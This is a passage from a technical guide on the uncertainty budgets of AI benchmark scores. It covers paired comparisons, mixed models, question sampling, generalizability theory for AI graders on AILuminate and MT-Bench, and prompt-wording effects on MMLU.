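where u_A and u_B are the two models' standard uncertainties and r is the correlation between their scores on individual questions. It is the law of propagation applied to a difference. An evaluator can get the same answer by subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question and calculating the standard error of those differences.

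Suppose a second model scores 82% over ten runs of the same 198 questions, with a between-item variance of 0.11 and the same within-item variance as the first. The 3-point gap in benchmark accuracy has a standard uncertainty of 0.6 points, so the first model is clearly better on these questions. For generalized accuracy, the uncertainty would be 3.2 points if the two models' results were unrelated. If their chances of success have a correlation of 0.5 across questions, it falls to 2.3 points. The gap is still only 1.3 times its uncertainty, so the models are not clearly different in generalized accuracy, and a different set of 198 questions could easily reverse their order.

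Zhou and colleagues compared each of their 16 models with the next one in the ranking, accounting for the fact that both had answered the same problems. When they treated those problems as a sample from a larger set, they could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 pairs at the 95% level.

Repeating runs helps more when comparing models than when scoring a single model. Wang, a researcher at Meta, studied well over 100,000 pairs of models and found that run noise in the paired differences usually exceeded the noise from the choice of questions. Pairing cancels much of the variation in question difficulty that the models share but none of the run noise, so run noise makes up more of what is left. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an evaluator who ignores the pairing and runs each model once needs a gap of 11 points for significance. Pairing the results or averaging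 over repeated runs lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repetition helps less at low temperatures. On CRUXEval, another programming benchmark, question noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and run noise was larger at 0.8.

Wang and Ye disagree about which accuracy a comparison should use. Wang accepts counting only run noise in special cases alone, such as a driving theory test with published questions or a list of important open problems. He argues that everyone else cares about the ability behind the score. Ye thinks the fixed benchmark is the right target when someone compares two models on the same problems, since a repeat of the evaluation would use those problems again. Ye's choice suits a developer checking an update, but an interval for benchmark accuracy would make a buyer overconfident, so Wang's choice suits a buyer better.

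### Mixed models for right and wrong answers

The analysis so far uses only averages and variances. Keller and colleagues also fitted generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), which describe how a language model's ability and a question's difficulty produce right and wrong answers. Statisticians have long used GLMMs in other fields, but AI evaluators rarely do. A simple version works as follows.

1. The evaluator expresses each chance of success, p, as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A chance of 50% becomes 0, 88% becomes 2 and 98% becomes about 4. Log-odds can take any value, so adding or subtracting never produces a probability below 0 or above 1.
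2. She writes the log-odds for a language model on a question as the model's ability minus the question's difficulty.
3. She gives each language model its own ability but treats the difficulties as draws from a normal curve with an average of zero and an unknown spread. The word "mixed" refers to this combination of fixed and random quantities.
4. Software finds the abilities and the spread that best explain all the right and wrong answers, and estimates a difficulty for every question.
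5. To get generalized accuracy, she converts back to probabilities and averages over the whole curve of difficulties.

The last step matters because the conversion is nonlinear. A language model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of answering a question of average difficulty correctly. If the difficulties have a standard deviation of 2, its chance is 50% on a question one standard deviation harder than average and 98% on a question one standard deviation easier. Harder questions lower its accuracy more than easier ones raise it, so its generalized accuracy is about 78%.

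Variances from a mixed model are on the log-odds scale too, so an evaluator can't enter them directly in a budget in percentage points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which fits such a model to 29,923 results from AI agents, uses the conventional value π²/3, about 3.3, for the variance within a task. That value isn't comparable with 0.0375. An evaluator can convert a small uncertainty in the log-odds to the score scale by multiplying it by the GUM's sensitivity coefficient, which is p(1 − p). Near a score of 85%, an uncertainty of 0.2 in the log-odds corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points.

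With the mixed models, NIST obtained narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than from averages alone. The models also showed that the chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 language models. The question writers' difficulty labels had little connection with the estimated difficulties. The median estimated difficulty was nearly the same for all three levels shown, from undergraduate to expert. Either people and language models find different questions hard, or the labels are poor even for people.

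The mixed models also revealed differences between tasks with similar average scores. A group of the language models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the table task, their answers to each question were more consistent across runs, but results varied more from question to question. Rerunning the same questions should therefore change the score less on the table task than on the fallacies task, while writing new questions should change it more.

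The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, and NIST recommends the method only when the statistical model fits the data well. One is that answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known, which may not hold for questions about a shared passage. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the same assumption in item response theory, the corresponding method in educational testing. Test designers who use that method often add a lower limit for guessing. A simple mixed model has no such limit, so its predicted chance of a correct answer falls towards zero on very hard questions, although random guessing among four choices is right 25% of the time.

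The simple model also gives each question one difficulty for all language models. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) shows that this assumption can be far from true on BIG-Bench Hard. Phi and DeepSeek had similar overall accuracy, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of them was right. Phi scored 92% on a task about the order of adjectives and 22% on a task about geometric shapes, while DeepSeek scored 56% on both, so no single pair of task difficulties fits both models. An evaluator can add a term for each combination of model and task, but must then estimate many more quantities from the same answers.

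### Are the questions a random sample?

Both the usual standard error and the mixed model treat the benchmark as a random sample from a population of questions. Miller explicitly assumes this population, which he calls hypothetical, infinite and unseen.

Benchmark makers rarely draw their questions at random from a larger population. Zhou and colleagues took the 100 newest public problems from the website LeetCode, later dropping one. They concede that this is a complete count of one period rather than a random sample, and that treating it as a sample from a population is an idealisation. Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, recount that the makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, checked the difficulty of candidate questions against leading language models. A benchmark filtered this way represents questions that were hard for a particular generation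 of models. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) examined 25 benchmarks in seven fields and found widespread large gaps in their coverage of difficulty.

Even a weak correlation between selection and outcome can bias an estimate and make its intervals unreliable. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) reports an experiment in which responses that people had rejected were about twice as likely as others to enter the sample. With a sample of 5%, the correlation was only 0.029. Yet the bias persisted as the sample grew, and nominal 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time.

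The way questions are selected can also make the formula overstate the uncertainty. If designers balance a benchmark's subjects and difficulty levels, two benchmarks built to the same plan will differ less than two random samples would.

In a GUM budget, the entry for the choice of questions looks like a Type A evaluation, but it depends on a judgement that the questions resemble a random draw from some population. The evaluator has many questions but has seen the procedure for choosing them carried out only once. She should name the population and say why the questions might resemble a random draw from it. If she suspects that they differ systematically from the population, she needs a separate Type B entry, because the formula doesn't account for that difference.

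Sometimes the evaluator can test for such a difference. *CleanScore* (2026) proposes writing several fresh versions of each public question and comparing a model's results on the old and new versions. A lower score on the fresh versions would show that the public questions overstate performance on new ones, but it would not prove that the model had seen the public questions in training. If she can neither defend the population nor test it, she can still report benchmark accuracy, which doesn't need a population.

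### A published budget with two lines

Leelawat and Griffin, of University College London, published a small uncertainty budget for a benchmark they adapted from the detective board game Watson & Holmes. A language model reads the opening of a case, visits locations one at a time to collect clues, and answers questions after each visit. Each answer earns between 0 and 3 marks. The benchmark has 37 questions in 11 cases. GPT-5 averaged 2.10 marks and GPT-4.1 averaged 1.45.

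| Component | How they evaluated it | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of questions | Standard deviation of 0.89 between questions, ÷ √37 | 0.15 |
| Variation between runs | Standard deviation over five complete runs | 0.08 |
| Combined | Square root of the sum of squares | 0.17 |

The stated measurand is performance on questions in the style of Watson & Holmes, estimated from a single run. This is a generalized accuracy, so the budget should include both the choice of questions and the variation between runs. For performance on these 37 questions alone, only the 0.08 from variation between runs would remain. The choice of questions accounts for about three-quarters of the combined variance, so averaging five runs would lower the combined uncertainty only to 0.15.

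The budget may count some run noise twice. If the 0.89 comes from single runs, it already includes that noise, and the correct total is 0.15. The grouping of questions into cases could have a larger effect and raise the total, because a model that follows a false trail may lose several answers at once. If scores on the questions within each case were perfectly correlated, the benchmark would have only 11 independent observations, the component for questions would be about 0.27, and the total would be about 0.28. The true total is probably in between, and could be calculated from the scores for individual questions.

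Leelawat and Griffin also use 0.17 as a threshold when they compare prompts, treating smaller differences as unlikely to be meaningful. But the prompts were tested on the same 37 questions, which means that much of the largest uncertainty component cancels when their scores are subtracted. A paired comparison could therefore detect smaller effects.

Leelawat and Griffin's comparison of models with people shows how quickly a wider claim adds uncertainty. GPT-4.1's score puts it at the 53rd percentile of human players. The 95% interval is from the 45th to the 61st percentile if it allows only for variation between runs, and from the 34th to the 71st if it allows only for the choice of questions. But the human scores come from just five students, and adding that third source of uncertainty to the other two widens the interval to between 0 and the 91st percentile. That interval still excludes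 uncertainty about the marking, which they gave to a language model.

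## Disagreement between AI graders: AILuminate and MT-Bench

A language model marked the answers in the Watson & Holmes benchmark, and another model might have marked them differently. An evaluator can check this by having several graders mark the same answers. The marks will differ for several reasons: some answers are better than others, some graders are stricter, and some graders are strict only about certain answers. Researchers in educational testing had the same problem with examiners marking essays, and developed generalizability theory to separate the causes.

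### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory divides the error in a score by source, whereas the older classical test theory divides a score into a true part and a single error. *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), by Lee Cronbach and colleagues, set out the theory, and Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) gave it a standard modern treatment.

Suppose three graders each mark the same long list of answers from three AI systems, and the average marks out of 100 are as follows.

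| | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 80 | 74 | 86 | 80 |
| System B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| System C | 60 | 54 | 66 | 60 |
| Average | 70 | 66 | 74 | 70 |

The systems are the *object of measurement* because the evaluator wants to know about them. The grader is a *facet*, a condition of measurement that could have been different. Items, prompts and runs can be facets too. The design is *crossed* because every grader marked every system. If each grader had marked only one system, the evaluator could not have told whether a high score came from a good system or a lenient grader.

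Each mark is a sum of effects. Grader 3 gave system A 86, which is the overall average of 70, plus 10 because A is a good system, plus 4 because grader 3 is lenient, plus 2 left over. The leftover is an *interaction*: grader 3 likes A more than general leniency explains. (It also contains random noise, which the evaluator can separate only by having the graders mark the same answers again.)

The first stage of the analysis, the generalizability study or G study, estimates a variance component for each effect. The squares of the nine residuals add up to 48, with four degrees of freedom, so the interaction component is 48/4 = 12. The variance of the three system averages is 100. Each average covers three graders, so this variance includes a third of the interaction component, which is 4. Subtracting 4 leaves 96 for the systems. The same subtraction from the variance of the grader averages leaves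 12 for the graders.

The second stage, the decision (D) study, uses these components to predict the precision of other designs. If one randomly chosen grader marks a system, the error variance is 12 for leniency plus 12 for the interaction, which gives a standard uncertainty of 4.9 points. Averaging over three graders divides both variances by three and reduces the uncertainty to 2.8 points. Leniency cancels out when systems are compared, because a lenient grader raises every system's score equally, leaving only the interaction as a source of error.

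Analysts often express the precision of a comparison as a generalizability coefficient, which is the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance. The coefficient is 96/(96 + 12) = 0.89 for one grader and 96/(96 + 4) = 0.96 for three. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, teaches evaluators to use such predictions to decide how many items and graders they need.

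The analyst first has to make two choices. One is the object of measurement, which depends on the question. In *Generalizability of High Frequency Oscillation Evaluations in the Ripple Band*, reviewers examined short stretches of brain recordings for a particular signal. The object was the stretch when the question was whether it contained the signal, but the reviewer when the question was how strict each reviewer was.

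The other choice is whether to treat a facet as random or fixed. Graders are a random facet if they stand for a larger set of interchangeable graders, and a fixed facet if they are the only graders of interest. *Reliability of health-related quality-of-life assessments made by older adults and significant others* compared ratings from two kinds of people and treated the rater as fixed, since its results were not meant to generalise to a third kind.

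### Three graders on AILuminate

AILuminate is a safety benchmark that tests how AI systems respond to hazardous requests. Solomon Messing, of New York University and MLCommons, the consortium that publishes AILuminate, used it in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* to demonstrate a framework called total evaluation error. The framework applies generalizability theory to the whole chain of steps behind a score. (Messing also applies it to ratings of political ideology and to MMLU, a multiple-choice test.)

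Messing took 36 requests, three from each of 12 hazard categories, and collected responses from four AI systems. Dropping three refusals left 141 items, each consisting of one request and one response. Three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, then graded every response as safe or unsafe. Each model graded each response eight times under every combination of five instruction wordings and three temperatures, which produced 50,760 verdicts and cost about $12. The official benchmark uses its own fixed set of grading models, so the results describe Messing's three graders rather than AILuminate's published grades.

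In the model, a verdict Y is the sum of an overall average μ, an effect for the item (I), the prompt wording (P), the temperature (T) and the grader (G), five interactions between pairs of these, and random noise e:

Y = μ + I + P + T + G + IP + IT + PT + IG + PG + e

IG, for example, is the extent to which a grader is harsher or milder on one response than that grader's general leniency and the response's general safety would predict. With N items, V prompts, M graders and R repetitions at one temperature, the variance of the average verdict is:

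[σ²(I) + σ²(IT)]/N + [σ²(P) + σ²(PT)]/V + σ²(IP)/(NV) + σ²(IG)/(NM) + σ²(PG)/(VM) + σ²(e)/(NVMR)

Each variance component is divided by the number of independent draws in the average. The prompt-by-grader term, σ²(PG), is not divided by the number of items, N, so adding items cannot reduce it.

The graders called 94% of the responses safe and mostly agreed. They differed on a few borderline cases, such as refusals that only some of them judged adequate. Because of those cases, the item-by-grader interaction makes up 43.9% of the variance of a single verdict, compared with less than 5% each for prompt wording and temperature. The share stayed between 33% and 45% when Messing left out each grader in turn, so a single unusual grader was not responsible.

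An uncertainty budget, however, needs the variance of the average, which has different shares. The choice of grader panel accounts for 43.8% of it, the item-by-grader interaction for 16.7%, and the prompt-by-grader interaction for 12.4%. Disagreements about particular responses partly cancel over 141 items and three graders. A grader's general leniency is the same on every item, so even a small difference in leniency, barely visible in single verdicts, remains after averaging over items. An evaluator who used the single-verdict shares as a budget would try to reduce the wrong component.

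Messing treats graders as fixed, so the variance formula has no term for their general leniency. The estimated safe rate is 94.2%, with a standard uncertainty of 1.4 percentage points under this formula. Including the panel's 43.8% share of the total variance raises the standard uncertainty to about 1.9 points.

### Predicting better designs

Such a test usually uses one grader, one prompt and one verdict per response. Messing's D study compared 360 alternatives. Three graders and three prompts, without repetition, would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Five prompts, three graders and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the usual design and reduce the error by only another 3%. Using fewer items and more graders would lower the standard error by 9% at the same cost as the usual design.

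Compared with the full experiment, doubling the number of items would lower the variance by 38.7%, using a single grader would raise it by 106%, and adding five repetitions would change it very little. Doubling the items halves the terms that shrink with the number of items, so those terms make up 77% of the variance in the formula. Adding items could not reduce the other 23%.

These figures are predictions from the fitted components, and they depend on the scale. Messing fitted the model directly to probabilities, which makes the predictions easy to calculate but works poorly when nearly all the verdicts are the same. On the log-odds scale, the item-by-grader interaction's share of the variance in single verdicts rises from 44% to 87%. The interaction is the largest component on both scales, but the 49% shouldn't be applied to a benchmark where half the responses are unsafe.

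Stronger graders can't be assumed to agree. Messing repeated the experiment on 24 responses with three sets of graders. The item-by-grader interaction made up 23.8% of the variance for the original three and 28.3% for three open-weight models, but 60.6% for GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Messing concludes that the disagreement is genuine rather than a sign of weak graders. With 24 responses, though, verdicts on two or three borderline ones could account for most of that difference.

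### Intervals that miss as the data grow

An evaluator who ignores the variation between graders will report too narrow an interval. Messing treated each of the 45 combinations of prompt, grader and temperature as if it were the only one an evaluator had used, and checked whether its 95% interval contained the average over all 45. The usual standard error was 43% too small on average, and intervals based on it contained the overall average in 80% of cases, compared with 93% for intervals from the full framework. The test measures how well one combination predicts the average of those in the study, and uses no independent knowledge of which responses were safe.

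Collecting more data can make this worse, because each new item narrows the interval without reducing any error the items share. In a simulation, Messing set the true average, gave prompts, temperatures and graders effects of similar size, and had each simulated evaluator use one prompt, one temperature and one grader. The usual 95% interval contained the true average 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% of the time with 2,000. Messing chose the effect sizes to make the mechanism visible, so the 5% is not an estimate for any real benchmark.

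Developers can also exploit the variation by testing several versions of a model and publishing the best score. Messing cites Singh and colleagues, who found that before launching Llama 4, Meta had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In a simulation based on ratings of political ideology from 1 to 5, a developer who picked the best of ten scores gained 0.26 points on average without any real improvement. Averaging over eight prompts reduced the gain by 12%, and averaging over three graders by 30%. An uncertainty interval for a single score does not account for this selection, so a reader also needs to know how many versions the developer tried.

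### Why one grader sets a ceiling

Messing's object of measurement is the response. For a leaderboard, the natural object is the AI system, and Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, analysed 350,000 verdicts on that basis. The data cover 42 systems, made by combining 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine language models graded their answers three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, three benchmarks of open-ended requests, and from a fourth set that Anand selected because systems scored differently on them. (For that set, the group of systems was slightly different.)

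When two systems answer the same questions and face the same graders, question difficulty and grader leniency cancel. The error variance that remains for each system is:

σ²(SI)/n_i + σ²(SG)/n_g + σ²(SIG)/(n_i n_g) + σ²(e)/(n_i n_g n_r)

Here S stands for the system, I for the item and G for the grader, and the n's are the numbers of items, graders and repetitions. The second term does not depend on the number of items. Suppose a grader favors one system's style and adds 0.3 points to each of that system's answers. The average bonus is 0.3 points whether the grader scores 10 answers or 10,000. A second grader has a different bias, which may partly offset the first, so only adding graders reduces this term.

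With one grader and an unlimited number of items, the other three terms vanish, and the generalizability coefficient approaches

σ²(S) / [σ²(S) + σ²(SG)]

Anand measured how high this ceiling is but doesn't claim credit for the algebra, which follows from the formulas in Brennan. The conventional threshold for adequate reliability is 0.8.

| Item set | Ceiling, nine graders | Ceiling, six current graders | Graders needed for 0.8, nine-grader data | Graders needed for 0.8, six-grader data |
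|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

(The last two columns assume 30 items and three repetitions.)

The nine graders include a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another grader accessed through a different provider. Anand regards the six current models as the better basis for conclusions. On MT-Bench, the ceiling of 0.600 for all nine graders means that their preferences for particular systems vary two-thirds as much as the systems themselves, compared with a quarter as much for the six current models.

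Anand writes that one current grader cannot reach 0.8 on MT-Bench with any number of items. The point estimate of the ceiling is below 0.8, but its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the data don't establish whether the ceiling is below 0.8, although its existence is much more certain than its value.

The grading instructions also affect the ceiling. All the results in the table come from one general instruction. When Anand regraded the MT-Bench answers using the benchmark's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched data from eight graders. (The match with the figure for six graders is a coincidence.) The number of graders needed fell from 18 to 3. Under these instructions, two graders marking 30 items reach a reliability of 0.75, while a single grader needs 77 items to reach it.

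A coefficient such as 0.8 is little help in judging whether a particular difference between two scores is real. Anand therefore calculates the smallest difference that would be significant at the 95% level, which is 1.96 times the square root of twice the error variance. On MT-Bench it is 0.63 points out of 5 with one grader and 30 items, and 0.54 with the benchmark's full 80 items. The 17 published improvements that Anand found on MT-Bench were all smaller than 0.54, with a median of 0.17 points on the same scale. The threshold is based on Anand's instructions and graders, and the benchmark's own instructions would lower it somewhat, but the median improvement is less than a third of it.

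### Asking which answer is better

Graders agree much more about systems when they compare two answers than when they assign marks. Anand had four graders compare 12 systems' answers to 24 questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, showing each pair in both orders. The ceiling was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1. Only 11 systems had complete data. Some systems were much weaker than others, which makes them easier to separate, but the ceiling was still at least 0.95 without the oldest models, so one grader is enough on this measure.

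The order of the answers introduces another error. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second. The advantage varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. In 53 published comparisons of this kind, the median improvement was 7.0 points, so an evaluator who always shows the new system first could get an improvement of typical size from the order alone. In the GUM's terms, this is a recognised systematic effect, and the evaluator should remove it by showing each pair in both orders. A fixed correction of 8.6 points would be worse because the effect varies so much between systems.

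Pairwise grading doesn't always produce agreement. When Messing's three graders compared pairs of texts for political ideology, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the first text in 5 to 15% of cases, GPT-4o in 22 to 34%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 55 to 71%, so an average would not describe any of them. This is compatible with Anand's finding, because Anand's ceiling reflects only disagreement about particular systems, and a grader's general preference for one position can cancel when each pair appears in both orders. But an evaluator who sees figures like these should investigate the graders' instructions before calculating an interval.

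### How much three graders reveal

Both studies use their graders to draw conclusions about grading in general, but three graders are very little evidence for that. Even if they were a random sample from a normally distributed population of graders, they leave only two degrees of freedom, so the 95% interval for the population's standard deviation would run from about half to more than six times the observed value. With nine graders, it would run from 0.7 to 1.9 times the observed value.

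Suppose three graders report safe rates of 92, 94 and 96%. The standard deviation is 2 points and the standard uncertainty of the mean is 1.2 points. With two degrees of freedom, the coverage factor at 95% is 4.3 instead of 2, so the expanded uncertainty is 5.0 points, and adding more responses will not reduce it.

Graders are not a random sample either. An evaluator picks well-known models that she can afford, and their developers may have trained them on similar text. Anand's six current graders come from two companies. In a separate test with five open-weight graders, disagreement between model families was 2.17 times as large as disagreement within them, after adjustment for differences in how the graders used the scale. Three graders from one family therefore provide less information than three independent ones. The duplicate grader and its twin disagreed at most 5% as much as distinct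 models did, so the duplicate added almost no information.

Messing treats graders as fixed because they are specific choices, not a sample from a meaningful population. The measurand is then the safe rate according to these three models, and differences in their leniency add no uncertainty. Like benchmark accuracy, this narrow figure is more useful to a developer checking an update than to a regulator, who wants to know how safe the system is rather than how GPT-4o in particular rates it. Nobody can reproduce the figure once a provider withdraws one of the models.

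Anand treats graders as draws from a "universe" of admissible graders, which suits the regulator's question better. But the result depends on which graders are included, and removing three graders raises the MT-Bench ceiling from 0.600 to 0.798. Anand advises stating the universe whenever reporting reliability.

When readers will take a published score as a fact about the system, leaving out differences between graders understates its uncertainty, so treating graders as a random effect is the better default. The evaluator doesn't have to estimate those differences from three graders alone, which give only two degrees of freedom. If earlier comparisons of many graders suggest that any competent one would come within 4 points of her panel's average, and every value in that range is equally plausible, she can enter a standard uncertainty of 4/√3 = 2.3 points as a Type B evaluation. This entry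 relies on judgement, as does the assumption that three conveniently chosen models represent all the others.

### Variance components in a GUM budget

A D study is nearly an uncertainty budget. Each variance component, divided by the number of draws, is the square of one contribution to the combined uncertainty. The evaluator can copy it into the budget table as a Type A entry with its degrees of freedom.

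It also finds interactions that a simpler budget would miss or attribute to the wrong source. An evaluator who follows the GUM's suggestion of changing one input at a time might try five prompts with a single grader and enter the variation under "prompt". On AILuminate, the prompt's wording had little effect overall, but its effect differed between graders, and this interaction made up 12.4% of the variance of the average. She could reduce it by adding graders or prompts, but the single-grader test would not show her that adding graders helps.

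Finding interactions requires crossed data. These were cheap for Messing to collect because the graders returned one-word verdicts, but they would be expensive if every combination needed a long attempt by an AI agent. Messing suggests starting with a pilot of 30 items, two prompts and three repetitions, which takes 180 calls and costs less than a dollar. However, a pilot with one grader cannot measure differences between graders, the largest source of uncertainty on AILuminate.

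The grader must also produce a new verdict for each repetition. In Anand's study, the service that relayed requests to the graders at first stored their replies, so 99.8% of the repeated verdicts were copies of the first. If these copies had been used, the noise component would have been zero and the graders would have looked perfectly consistent.

The predictions about adding graders hold up well within a panel. Averaging over k graders should divide the system-by-grader variance by k, so groups of two or three graders should have a half or a third of the variance for single graders. Anand randomly divided the graders into such groups many times and found between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted variance. This check cannot show whether the predictions hold for graders outside the panel.

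The coefficients do not belong in an uncertainty budget. They depend on how much the systems differ, so adding a few very weak systems to the comparison makes a benchmark look more reliable, even though the uncertainty of each score in points may not change. They also depend on what counts as a system. When Anand treated the 14 models, rather than the 42 combinations of model and prompt, as the objects of measurement, the MT-Bench ceiling under nine graders fell from 0.600 to 0.404.

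Generalizability theory has no way to include Type B information, such as a published error rate for a grader or an expert's opinion that the grading instructions are ambiguous. More seriously, it cannot detect an error that all the graders share. If all three label the same coded threat safe, their agreement makes the variance component for graders smaller.

Messing compared the three graders with the majority view of nine people on 50 responses about state institutions. A single combination of grader, prompt and temperature agreed with the majority 76.3% of the time on average. Averaging over graders and temperatures raised this to 80%, which still left disagreement on one response in five, although the people often disagreed among themselves too.

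Anand found a similar limit on SummEval, a collection of summaries that experts have also scored. Going from one grader and 10 items to nine graders and 50 items raised the reliability coefficient from 0.711 to 0.959. The correlation between the graders' and experts' rankings of the systems rose only from 0.596 to 0.710, and it stopped rising well before the largest panel. Replacing the AI graders with people would not have made the scores more repeatable, because the experts disagreed about particular systems more than the AI graders did. To estimate an error that the graders share, an evaluator needs a sample of trusted human labels. A GUM budget can then list the resulting correction and its uncertainty on a separate line.

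## Prompt wording: MMLU under five prompts

On AILuminate, the wording of the graders' instructions had little effect. Wording could matter more in the instructions given to the model being tested. Messing examined this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects that has an answer key and so needs no AI grader. Three models answered 200 of the questions under different wordings, at three temperatures, with eight runs of every combination.

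### Four prompts or five

Under four of the prompts, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%. The prompt and its interactions account for 2.7% of the variance of the overall average. Using one prompt instead of four would quadruple this contribution, but if nothing else changed, the standard uncertainty would rise by only about 4%. On this evidence, an evaluator has little reason to use extra prompts.

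Messing also tried a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many of the replies to it broke off partway. Messing excluded this prompt from the analysis, but calculated that including it and counting the incomplete replies as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%. If the other terms stayed the same, the standard uncertainty of the average would have been about 1.8 times as large.

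Both calculations are correct. Which one belongs in the budget depends on whether the fifth prompt gives the models the same task as the other four.

### Definitional uncertainty

This is definitional uncertainty, which the GUM calls by an older name, "intrinsic uncertainty". The length of a steel bar has it too if the temperature isn't stated. JCGM describes it as the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of a given measurand, so more questions and more runs cannot reduce it. Only a more detailed definition of the measurand can, and every change in that detail gives a different definitional uncertainty.

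*Titanic overconfidence* (2026), a paper on measurement in semiconductor manufacturing, gives the physical example of linewidth, the width of the lines on a chip. "Linewidth" can mean the width at the top of the line, the width at the bottom, or some kind of average, so two instruments can disagree even when both are right. When national laboratories compare their results, they first try to agree on a definition and then correct each measurement to fit it.

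Benchmarks have had the same problem. ARC is a set of multiple-choice science questions with an easier and a harder part. Some evaluators show the model all the options together, while others have it consider each option separately. According to *In Case You Missed It* (2024), 21% of the easier questions and 31% of the harder ones can hardly be answered without seeing the other options. One example is a question that asks which of four materials conducts heat best. Both methods produce a number called "accuracy on ARC", and better statistics would not remove the difference between the two numbers.

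"Accuracy on MMLU" is just as vague about which prompt to use. Its definitional uncertainty is small if the reader has only prompts like Messing's four in mind, and large if the reader would also accept the fifth.

### Who decides which prompts are equivalent?

Under Messing's proposed test, prompts are equivalent if they have the same task, answer format, required level of reasoning and scoring. They may differ in vocabulary and sentence structure. The fifth prompt fails the test because its answer format is different.

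An evaluator can apply this test without looking at any scores, and should do so before the first run. If she dropped prompts because their scores were unusual, the prompt component would be small even for a model whose scores depend heavily on wording.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) uses a different test, which counts a change to a prompt as preserving its meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the prompt still contains everything needed to find it. The fifth prompt passes, because leaving letters out of the instructions doesn't change the correct answer to any MMLU question. So two reasonable tests give different results for the one prompt that moves the share from 2.7% to 70%.

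Whether to count incomplete replies as failures depends on how the score will be used. For someone who wants to know what the models have learned about law or chemistry, an incomplete reply is a fault in the test, and the best remedy is to run the fifth prompt again with longer replies allowed. But a company has good reason to count those replies as failures if its own product will cut off long replies and its customers will not ask for answers as a letter.

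The makers of a benchmark are best placed to set a default, because everyone who publishes a score on it can then follow the same rule. If they haven't set one, the evaluator decides, and should publish each prompt with its score so that readers with another use in mind can recalculate. A developer testing its own model has an interest in finding that the prompts with low scores were not equivalent.

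### Why other estimates are larger

Romanou and colleagues report much larger effects than Messing's 1.4-point range. They altered the questions of eight benchmarks, including MMLU, in four ways: introducing typos, extra spaces, and split or merged words; padding the prompt with spaces, quotation marks or line breaks; adding context, such as a persona or an emotional phrase; and having GPT-4o paraphrase the questions. The table shows how many points a model lost under the worst alteration of each kind, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

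| Model | Changes to words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from the prompts they include. Messing's four are most like the paraphrases, which lowered the score of every model in the table except GPT-5 by less than a point. Prompts written by people may have a larger effect. Romanou and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's paraphrases make questions easier by standardising the language. Messing, who also used a language model to write variants, treats the resulting estimates of prompt sensitivity as lower bounds.

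The size of the effect also depends on the model. Padding lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model in the study, by more than ten times as much as it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's. But typos and similar changes hurt both commercial models about as much as the open ones. Step-by-step reasoning barely helped, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average loss on the most damaging word changes from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Both commercial models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more robust.

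The table also reports losses under the *worst* alteration of each kind, and the worst of several results is lower than a typical one even if the results differ only by chance. A standard uncertainty describes the spread over all the alterations, which is smaller than the worst-case loss.

Romanou and colleagues also report that alterations account for about half of the variance for most of the open models, and for more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. These shares can't be compared with Messing's 2.7% because they are shares of the variance of single answers. A model could score 80% under each of ten prompts but miss different questions every time. The share would be high because the model's answers depend heavily on the prompt, but the score would stay the same, so its budget would need almost no prompt component. The shares also include run noise because each altered question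 got only one run, so Romanou and colleagues call them upper bounds.

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the most frequently quoted figure, which is older. It varied only the formatting of prompts that contained a few solved examples, and found differences of up to 76 percentage points with LLaMA-2-13B. That is the extreme for one early open model, so it would be a poor estimate of the prompt component for a 2026 model, though the sensitivity persisted in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions.

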